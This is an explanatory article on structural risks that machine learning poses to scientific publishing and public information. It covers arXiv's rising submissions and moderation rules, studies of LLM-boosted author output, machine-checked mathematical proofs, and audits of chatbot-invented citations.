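# Gradual harms of machine learning to knowledge and public information, compared with catastrophic loss of control

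## What structural risk from machine learning means

Structural risk from machine learning is risk that comes from how the technology changes people's incentives and surroundings, rather than from a single malfunction or ill-intentioned user. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its best-known products are large language models (LLMs), which train on large amounts of text to produce text. People use them every day to draft, translate, write code and look things up. Individually, most of these uses do no harm and many do some good. The worry is their combined effect on science and on the information ecosystem (the people, publishers, platforms and tools through which a public gets and tests its information) once very many people work this way.

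Loss of control is a different danger, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. A flood of mediocre research papers seems to have little in common with a runaway AI system. Much of the vocabulary for comparing them goes back to a short article from February 2019.

### Accidents, misuse and what they leave out

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the AI governance researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the two categories into which analysts at the time divided the dangers of AI. Accident risk is harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. Misuse risk is harm from someone using a system to do damage, for instance by spreading deepfakes (realistic but synthetic photos, video or audio) to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider both categories useful but object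 that they draw attention to the last step before the harm, the person who misused the tool or the system that failed, when the causes often go back much further. They argue that policy then focuses on the same step, with ethics guidelines for engineers, limits on access and punishment for culprits.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railways of 1914, which on one well-known reading helped to bring on the First World War. Trains ran on interlocking schedules, so a government could not mobilise partially or slowly and had to decide fast. States that mostly wanted to defend themselves ended up in a very large war, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example shows what a structural cause would look like but proves little more.

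They propose testing for a structural cause by imagining that one person had behaved better, for example that a malicious user lost access or a careless engineer took more care. In a plain accident or case of misuse, that change would remove most of the danger. If the cause is structural, the risk would stay about the same, because everyone else would still be under the same pressure. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope got so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

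Technology and its surroundings influence each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of technology changing its surroundings is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after a first attack. If AI made submarines and missiles easier to track, that confidence would weaken, and a state with purely defensive aims might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. The fighting that followed might not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They also mention less extreme cases, in which AI may produce monopolies by favouring big firms, or reduce privacy by making personal data easier to collect and sell.

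The pressures people work under also affect how they build technology. Investigations of Uber's fatal self-driving crash in early 2018 showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have been under the same pressure.

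*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies this idea to the companies that build today's models. It argues that they may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety process, because the drift works through those processes. The paper argues by analogy from a pattern common to three past technological disasters, so its argument depends on how well AI companies fit that pattern.

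### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call much of this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on others and so is left out of the decision that causes it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. In research, a scientist who posts another paper gains a line on a CV, but the people who have to check whether the paper is right are often volunteers, and the scientist doesn't take their time into account when deciding to post it.

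A tool can make this worse even when it works perfectly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a paper takes 100 hours to write and 15 hours of volunteers' time to check. It is worth 30 hours of effort to its author's career, but only 25 to everyone together, author included, because part of the author's gain is a rival's loss. The author does not write it, since 100 hours is more than it is worth to them. If an LLM cuts the writing time to 20 hours, the author writes the paper and gains the equivalent of 10 hours. But writing and checking it take 35 hours in total, so everyone together loses the equivalent of 10 hours.

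Let *b* be the paper's worth to its author, *v* its worth to everyone, *c* the time it takes to write and *k* the time it takes to check, all in hours. The author writes the paper when *b* > *c*, but it is worth having only when *v* > *c* + *k*. A tool that lowers only *c* leads authors to write more papers, and some of these will be worth having. For example, a paper worth 200 hours to the world but only 30 to its author would have gone unwritten without the tool. With the tool, the author writes it, and the world gains 165 hours after subtracting the time spent writing and checking. If the same tools also make checking faster, the losses from papers not worth having shrink. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether faster writing is good or bad for science, and somebody has to measure the effect.

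One scientist who declines to use machine learning to produce more papers would hardly shorten the queue for volunteer reviewers. Where hiring committees count papers, that scientist would also fall behind colleagues who do use it. Use could even reinforce itself, because the tool raises output, higher output raises the number of papers that committees expect, and that expectation leads more scientists to use the tool. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, treats such feedback loops as a separate class of structural risk, alongside risks that start from social conditions and risks that start from an AI system. Kilian's examples are mostly military and commercial races, but the same mechanism could operate in scientific publishing.

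### The chain of knowledge production

Knowledge production is the series of steps by which people find claims, write them up, check them, store them, use them and teach them to their successors. Machine learning can affect every step, and its effects on one step carry over to the next.

Machine learning tools that work best where data are plentiful may draw researchers towards questions that suit the tools, and affect how thoroughly they explore other questions. LLMs save time in writing, which may lead to more preprints (research papers posted publicly before peer review) and so more work for the people who check papers. Errors that the checkers miss enter journals and databases, where later readers can find and cite them. These errors can include hallucinations, which are fluent model outputs that state something false or cite something that does not exist.

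Developers also train new models on stored text. When earlier models generated much of that text, the new models' output can become less varied and less accurate, which researchers call model collapse.

The next link is use, the only one most of the public sees. Readers who once opened a source may now ask an answer engine (a search tool or chatbot that answers directly instead of sending them to another site). The site that paid for the original work may then lose the visit and the income from it. How people get their answers also affects what they believe and whom they trust. The last link is teaching. Novices learn a good deal by doing tasks that experts find routine, and cognitive offloading (letting a tool do mental work that people would otherwise do themselves) may take that practice away.

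Today's students will make and check the discoveries of the next decade, so the harm from worse teaching might not appear for years, and would then appear in how well discoveries are made and checked. Benefits also pass from one stage to the next. For example, a tool that catches errors during checking helps everyone who later relies on the record.

### The dispute over the category

As the term spread, people began to use it for different things. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) tried to clarify it in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They argue that structure is first of all a perspective, in which one asks of any risk how far incentives push even competent and well-meaning people into harmful actions. One can look at the Uber crash this way and also call it an accident. On this view, structural risks are not a separate category from accidents and misuse, so it makes no sense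 to ask what share of AI risk is structural. A better question is how much structural causes matter to a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

They still find two groupings useful. The first holds AI risks with structural causes, like the disabled brake. The second holds harms that AI helped cause but that hardly look like AI risks. In one example that bears directly on public information, LLMs make mass misinformation cheaper, bad actors produce more of it, people find it harder to trust what they read online, and societies then struggle to coordinate in a crisis. This example involves malice as well as incentives, which is why neither grouping excludes misuse. Clarke later went further in a comment under the post, arguing that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often a mixture, and that it is unclear what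 it would mean for a case to be "mostly" one of them.

*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) argues against the older pair of terms. (X-risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) Krueger thinks that calling such a catastrophe an accident excuses developers who should have known better, and that calling it misuse suggests someone intended it, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects it to come from somewhat selfish people who accept a little risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves, which is again an externality. He also holds that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, but he offers no estimate to support this. He recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, although they had warned against claims about what share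 of the risk is structural.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the word "accident" invites blame when a company has put a product on the market. He noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger conceded the point about rhetoric but stood by his description. He answered that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, defended a narrower distinction, between an AI system doing what its designers specifically intended and doing what they never wanted. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every case, and gave the example of a war in which AI systems serve both sides and humanity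 dies in the crossfire.

One problem is that "accident" and "misuse" distinguish too few degrees of fault. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post borrows a longer scale from law, running from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one) and negligence (a chance one should have known about) to accident. A scientist who posts a weak paper knows that somebody will have to check it, so imposing that work ranks near the top of the scale, though the harm is tiny. Blame of this kind changes very little when it is spread over thousands of authors. The committee that counts papers and the company that sells the writing tool are better placed to change what everyone does, and calling the risk structural is no reason to excuse them. Shah's objection applies when people blame the incentives without asking who set them.

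### Uses and limits of the term

Later papers have kept the term. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper, adopted the split into accident, misuse and structural risks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe also co-wrote, distinguishes four areas of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The four are misuse; misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent; mistakes, in which a system causes harm without knowing it; and structural risks. Structural risks are harms from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety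 controls would have prevented. The cause must also extend over a long enough period that people could, in principle, counteract it.

This is the most usable definition available, mainly because it shows where to look for a remedy. If repairing one model would not help, the remedy has to change what many people do at once, through rules, prices or professional customs. Shah and colleagues say that such risks often need new norms or institutions and an approach tailored to each risk, and they leave them out of their technical programme. That choice reflects what a developer can do and is not evidence that the risks are small. Coordination is still possible, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

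The boundaries of structural risk are vague. Shah and colleagues classify active loss of control under misalignment, but their list of structural risks includes a gradual loss of control, in which AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities (other writers call it gradual disempowerment). A risk can be both structural and a loss of control, because "structural" describes a kind of cause and "loss of control" an outcome. Usage also varies. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) uses "structural harms" to mean entrenched bias against particular groups and puts feedback loops under another heading. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "systemic risks" for harms that arise without any single AI system behaving badly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares several such schemes and finds the sorting "fairly subjective".

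Naming a risk also doesn't show that the harm has occurred. *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), calls the structural risks of agents mostly theoretical so far. That judgement concerns agents that replace human operators on a large scale. It doesn't address what effects people's everyday use of LLMs for writing and searching has already had.

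The definition gives its oddest results when one company is very large. Shah and colleagues' examples of structural risk include a world in which everyone relies on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions. This example may not meet their own test, since changing that assistant might undo the harm. An answer engine used by most of a country would raise the same difficulty, because it could do harm without anyone making a mistake or intending damage, yet one firm's decision could remove most of the problem.

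## More papers than volunteers can check

LLMs have cut the time it takes to write a scientific paper, but the people who check papers have no more hours than before. The imbalance is easiest to see at arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, which hosts papers in physics, mathematics, computer science, economics and several other fields. Volunteer experts moderate submissions before they appear, deciding whether each paper is original and substantial enough to interest other researchers and whether it is in the right subject category. They don't referee papers as a journal would.

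### How a small rise becomes a long delay

As submissions increase, delays grow slowly at first, then sharply as submissions approach the number moderators can check. Suppose moderators can check an average of *C* papers a day and an average of *A* arrive, at random times and needing varying amounts of attention. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(*C* − *A*) days. If moderators can check 100 papers a day and 80 arrive, the average is a twentieth of a day. If 99 arrive, an increase of less than a quarter, the average is a full day, which is twenty times as long.

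When more papers arrive than the moderators can check, the backlog grows daily until they find help, work less carefully or turn papers away. A bad paper takes as much of their time as a good one, and may take more if they argue over it or its author appeals. Bad papers therefore lengthen the wait for people who submit good ones.

### The growth at arXiv

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's own blog. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two, so growth went from about 10 per cent a year to about 40 per cent. The submissions of September 2026 also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

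arXiv's *Annual Report 2023* gives a count of 205 moderators. In October 2023, the busiest month up to then, arXiv received 20,710 submissions, or about 101 per moderator. The same 205 people would have had about 197 each in September 2026. arXiv has probably recruited more since. If it had kept adding 17 a year, as it did in 2023, and nobody had left, it would have about 256 moderators with 158 papers each. To bring the load back to its 2023 level, it would need about 400. These are averages over some 150 subject categories, so some moderators will have far more to do than others.

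Each paper also seems to create more work than it used to. arXiv's support team handled just over 3,000 tickets in October 2023, or roughly 15 for every 100 submissions, and by September 2026 the rate had risen to about 22 for every 100. The 2023 report already noted that moderators had so many papers each that holds (papers kept back for a closer look) were becoming longer and more frequent.

The growth is uneven. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault (2026), a reporter at the news site 404 Media, reports the sixfold rise for computer science as a whole. That would require computer science to have made up less than a fifth of arXiv's submissions in 2024, so IT之家's account is more plausible.

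In theoretical high-energy physics the rise is much smaller. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, first reported that submissions in that category had nearly doubled in a year. A reader then pointed out that the count used the date of each paper's latest revision. Submissions between 1 January and 1 February, counted by original date, rose from 544 in 2025 to 617 in 2026, or 13 per cent. Woit concluded that the flood had not reached the field yet.

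Other servers report similar pressure. The engineering server engrXiv now declines roughly half of its submissions, many of which look plausible at first but make no sense when read closely (*wrap of 2025*, 2025). *Nature* expects the most popular servers to post more than 900,000 preprints in 2026, a quarter more than in 2025 and about twice as many as in 2022. The Russian news site 72news.ru, which reported this estimate in *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), adds that the total counts some papers more than once because authors post them on several servers.

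### What LLMs did to authors' output

These counts show that submissions rose after LLMs spread, which is weak evidence that LLMs caused the rise. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead looked at individual authors, using 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv, 221,000 from the biology server bioRxiv, and 676,000 from SSRN, a server for the social sciences, law and the humanities.

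Few authors of that period declared their use of LLMs, so the researchers inferred it from the wording of abstracts. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023, and compared later abstracts with the word frequencies typical of the human and GPT-3.5 versions. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that passed a set threshold. They compared each adopter's monthly output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using an LLM. They left out the core AI subfields, which were growing quickly anyway.

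Adopters' output rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN, relative to the comparison group. The often-quoted range of 23.7 to 89.3 per cent comes from splitting these results by authors' background. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, from 43.0 per cent on arXiv to 89.3 per cent on bioRxiv. Authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained 23.7 per cent on arXiv and 46.2 per cent on SSRN. Names and institutions are a crude guide to first language, but the pattern fits the view that LLMs help most where writing in English was the obstacle. If so, some of the extra papers are good science that used to lose out to better-written papers.

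Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Their detector misses authors who edit the model's text heavily, and it cannot tell which co-author used the model. Authors who are about to publish more may also be more likely to take up a new tool. Posting more papers also gives the detector more chances to flag an author.

Even if the arXiv result is correct, it is too small to explain the later growth in submissions there. If every author had adopted an LLM and submitted 36 per cent more papers, submissions would have grown by only that much, but they grew by 96 per cent between September 2024 and September 2026. The study's data also end before that surge began. The rest of the growth may come from better models, new authors, or people who submit far more than any adopter in the study did, but nobody has yet separated their effects.

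### Why good prose stopped being a useful sign

More papers would be less of a problem if moderators and editors could still spot the weak ones quickly. Many used the writing as a rough guide to quality, because clear, complex scientific prose took time and command of the subject, and authors who wrote carefully had often done careful research.

To test whether complex writing is still a sign of quality, Kusumegi and colleagues scored each text with a standard formula based on the length of its sentences and words. As a stand-in for quality, they checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers.

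Good papers can take years to appear, so publication within such a short period is a poor measure of merit. The researchers therefore repeated the test on all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviewers' reports and scores. They found the same reversal, and found it again with other features of style, including promotional language.

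LLMs make complex prose easy to produce, which explains why complexity would stop indicating a paper's quality, but not why the relationship turned negative. One possibility is that authors with weak results rely on the model most. Whatever the reason, an editor who still trusts elaborate writing will now tend to favour the weaker LLM-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on an author's reputation and university instead, which would undo much of what researchers outside the English-speaking world have gained.

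They also found that, after adopting LLMs, authors were 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months younger on average. These authors did not tend to cite more famous papers. LLMs may therefore help people find work in the literature, even as they add to the number of papers.

### arXiv's new rules

arXiv has responded with a series of restrictions, most of which Gault describes. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers (arguments for a point of view) in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. An LLM can produce either kind of paper without a new experiment or theorem, so the choice made sense. But authors of good surveys now have to wait for a journal or conference, and the work of checking moves to reviewers there, who are often volunteers themselves.

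In November arXiv announced that it would require an English version of any paper written in another language. Physics Today reported that the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, which administrators described as record pushback. Ralph Wijers, an astrophysicist who then chaired arXiv's Editorial Advisory Council, gave two reasons for the requirement: moderators can't judge papers they can't read, and papers in English reach more people.

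arXiv next changed who may submit. Until January 2026, a new author could qualify with an academic email address. From 21 January, the date given on arXiv's *latest news* page, this was no longer enough, and newcomers needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author. This requirement makes it harder to create throwaway accounts, but it also makes it harder for honest newcomers who know nobody on arXiv to submit. It does not limit established authors who submit too much.

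In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who post LLM output without checking it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as a reference to a paper that does not exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. After the year, an author can ask to be reinstated. In some cases arXiv will first require peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts the restriction after three such papers.

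Some scholars thought a one-year ban was too long for a first offence, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the rule as a way to act against paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubted that arXiv could enforce it. Thousands of papers a year might break the rule, and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, which would take up the scarce time the rule is supposed to save. If they pursued only a few cases, careless authors would face little risk of a ban.

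The suspension rule also targets carelessness rather than weak research. An author who deletes the model's notes and checks the references can still submit a worthless paper. Richardson also objected more broadly that arXiv exists to share research quickly, not to certify it. But in computer science, a paper on arXiv can already bring its author some prestige, which gives people a reason to post weak work there.

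On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Moderators had previously restricted individual authors at their discretion. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who chairs the Editorial Advisory Council, said that a relatively small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time. Other people's papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

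If a few authors cause most of the trouble, it is fair to ask why the limit applies to every author. Gooding (2026) noted a debate on this point on the blog of the security company Socket. A uniform rule spares moderators from having to decide, and defend, who counts as a nuisance. But the limit is easy to get round. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns submitting.

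arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was another record and 4.4 per cent more than in September, but October is a day longer, and submissions per day rose only about 1 per cent. Monthly growth had averaged nearly 3 per cent over the previous two years. One month of data is too little to show whether the limit slowed submissions. A limit per person can't cap the total, because about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach October's figure.

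A better test would be whether good papers now wait less and moderators have fewer papers to hold back. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap, meant to give arXiv time to improve its tools and procedures. arXiv could lift the limit in a day if it proved useless. Papers already public are harder to deal with, because arXiv treats them as part of the permanent scholarly record. It can mark a paper as withdrawn, but it considers removing one only when the submitter had no legal right to post it. The incentive to write too many papers also comes mostly from outside arXiv, from the committees that count them.

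### Machines that check papers

Machines might speed up the checking of papers as well as the writing. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest specialised "reviewer agents" that would look for inconsistent methods, verify claims and perhaps judge how new a result is. They leave open whether such agents would help reviewers concentrate on substance or create new problems.

Reviewers also have reasons to use LLMs. Reviewing is mostly unpaid, and doing it well earns little credit. Someone who has a chatbot write the whole report saves several hours, and if it misses an error, the harm falls almost entirely on others, which is the same externality as before. A reviewer who reads the paper and then asks a chatbot what they overlooked may do a better job than either would alone, but an editor may be unable to tell that report from one the chatbot wrote entirely. If the author and the reviewer both relied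 on the same model, a mistake that the model tends to miss could get past both of them.

A screening tool must also be very accurate to save time without doing harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8,000 of 40,000 monthly submissions are worthless, and that a tool flags 90 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the sound papers, or 10,400 papers in all. If moderators read only the flagged papers, their work falls by almost three-quarters, but 800 worthless papers get through unread and 3,200 sound ones are wrongly flagged. A trial that measured only how many bad papers the tool caught would miss the unfairness to the people who wrote those sound papers.

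arXiv already uses an algorithm to identify suspect papers. CERN Courier reports that rejection rates have climbed and that the number of papers held for review has climbed faster still, which puts a major strain on staff and volunteers. So far, then, automatic flagging has not relieved them of the work, since a person still has to look at each flagged paper. Sigurðsson says there is no lack of possible tools. The difficulty is the labour of testing them and building them into a working system, especially as they soon go out of date when AI tools improve and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

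AI can also help measure the effect of peer review. Ruslan Rust, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, and his colleagues used it to compare about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their peer-reviewed versions. According to 72news.ru, the main conclusions had changed substantially in only 10 per cent of cases, and half of the papers had changed only slightly. When conclusions changed, they tended to become more cautious. This is somewhat reassuring for people who read preprints, but the comparison covered only abstracts, and only preprints that a journal had accepted, so it is weak evidence about the papers that worry arXiv's moderators most.

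### Proofs that nobody has read

In mathematics, machines can already check some work more reliably than people can. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel tests every logical step against basic axioms, without the guesswork of an LLM. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. People need to spend almost no time checking the correctness of proofs written in this form.

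The remaining difficulty is understanding the papers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in mathematics and mathematical physics that an unreleased model had written, and withdrew three because of errors. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that the company claimed 372 groups of results, including partial ones. Computers had verified some of the manuscripts, but none had gone through peer review. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning on OpenAI's paid ChatGPT Pro plan. If each of the remaining 719 manuscripts took a week to study, one specialist would need almost 14 years to read them all.

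Before the release, in a joint statement on 11 September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said that AI companies harm mathematics and its community by treating open problems as benchmarks.

A more extreme case followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and he published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean said it had full confidence in the proof. Alpöge released no version for people to read. Such a version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

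Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) quotes this complaint from Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician well known for his work with Lean. The complaint matters because mathematicians use old proofs to find new ones. A method that settles one problem often helps with another, but only once somebody has understood it. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof should by definition be something people can share and learn from, a definition that Alpöge's code does not yet meet.

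One can accept the complaint without accepting the definition. A correct result is useful even when nobody can explain it. If the Riemann hypothesis were proved, for example, other mathematicians could rely on it instead of assuming it. An unread proof is also much less dangerous than an unread medical paper, because the proof checker's kernel has ruled out the most likely way it could mislead people. Mathematicians lack insight into the result, but they can still extract that from the proof later.

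Machines may help them do so. According to the commentator thezvi in *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That is still about 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page, and a short proof can be as hard to follow as a long one, but a group of specialists could work through it.

People are more likely to do this work if mathematicians reward it. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, argued that his profession should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing results. He also wants mathematicians to look for the right proof of a theorem once they have a first one. Universities would have to hire and promote people for that work, which now earns far less credit than proving a new theorem.

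## False results and invented references in the scientific record

Machine learning also gives overloaded reviewers more errors to catch, in at least three ways. Some authors copy references that a chatbot made up. Some use fast, easy analysis to test so many hypotheses that they find something publishable by chance alone. Others use machine learning as their research method and make mistakes that make their results look better than they are. All of this can happen without fraud, although people who commit fraud can use the same tools.

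### How a chatbot invents a reference

When asked for a reference, an LLM that cannot search the literature produces text that looks like one, often assembled from real pieces. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, gives an example from an experiment. The listed first author works on the subject, the co-authors have published with that person, and the volume and page numbers suit the journal. The DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) begins like the journal's others but leads nowhere. A reviewer would have to look the paper up to notice that the reference is invented.

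Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. In 55.4 per cent of answers, the models named a paper that the researchers could not find in four databases. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2 per cent, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3 per cent of the references it gave were invented. When models named a real paper with a working identifier, they listed its authors correctly only about half the time, typically giving the correct first author and making up the rest. Models that can search should do better, but the researchers did not test them.

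Authors who start with real references can also end up with false ones. According to the Chinese news site ifeng.com, the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed numbers, which identify papers in the main medical database, into a formatted reference list. They did not check the list, and most of its references matched no paper in public databases.

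### Why the audits disagree

Two large audits from May 2026 give very different totals. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in two scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Real references can also fail to match, for example because the source is obscure or the citation has a formatting error, so the researchers counted as hallucinated only the failures above the rate from before LLMs spread. They estimate at least 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

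In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked 97.1 million references in the open-access part of PubMed Central, covering more than three years, and found that 4,046 were invented. The share of papers that contained an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

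Both teams found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the later arrival of AI search and research assistants, which collect references for their users.

The preprints in the larger audit account for little of the difference between the two audits. Of the 12,738 invented references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for August 2025, 8,140 were in PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team also used. These made up 0.27 per cent of all references there. Topaz's team found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. At about 39 checked references a paper, that is roughly 0.013 per cent of references, or a twentieth of the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate.

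Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of references to check. Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed number, comparing each one with the paper listed under that number. They left out the other 23 per cent, which they describe as mostly websites, books and reports. But a paper that does not exist has no PubMed number, so an invented reference could enter their count only if it carried another paper's number. One commenter under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suspected that publishers' software attaches many of these numbers by mistake, and that the most blatant fakes are among the references the team left out. The commenter had found a materials-science article, outside the audit's range, with at least nine apparent inventions, including one attributed to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

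Three reviewers checked 500 entries for Topaz's team and judged that 91 per cent of the references its system called invented really were. The team did not measure how many invented references the system missed, so its total is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating a total without deciding which individual references are fake. But they have to assume that nothing other than invented references has made titles harder to match since 2022. Kusumegi and colleagues found that LLM users cite more books and newer work, which could inflate the estimate because databases may not list all of it. Zhao and colleagues report similar results from other versions of their analysis and regard their figure as a lower bound.

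*Nature*'s analysis, which Naddaf and Quill describe, supports the view that the *Lancet* audit missed many invalid references. The company Grounded AI used its software to rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked. Journalists then checked the worst 100 by hand, and 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6 per cent of the sample, more than seven times the *Lancet* rate for the same year, even though nobody checked the rest by hand. The comparison is rough because the two samples cover different fields. If the 1.6 per cent rate held for all of the roughly 7 million publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

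Topaz's group has since audited 500,000 papers outside medicine, in chemistry, physics, materials science, engineering and computing, and published the results in PNAS in October 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), the group checked 21.6 million references with a DOI and classified 1,135 of them, in 619 papers, as fabricated. Two experts confirmed 85.8 per cent of a random sample of 400 flagged references. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in the first quarter of 2026.

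This audit probably undercounts too, since it left out references without a DOI. It found 11.1 affected papers per 10,000 in computer science. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025, with a rate of about 260 per 10,000 in 2025. Researchers in that field may use LLMs more than most, but they also cite many preprints and conference papers, often without a DOI.

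*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education, checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. But at the field's main conference, the confirmed number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### What gets past moderators and reviewers

Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2 per cent of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators were therefore turning away some of the worst papers, even though they don't systematically check references. But they rejected so few papers that an estimated 78.8 per cent of non-existent references still appeared on arXiv.

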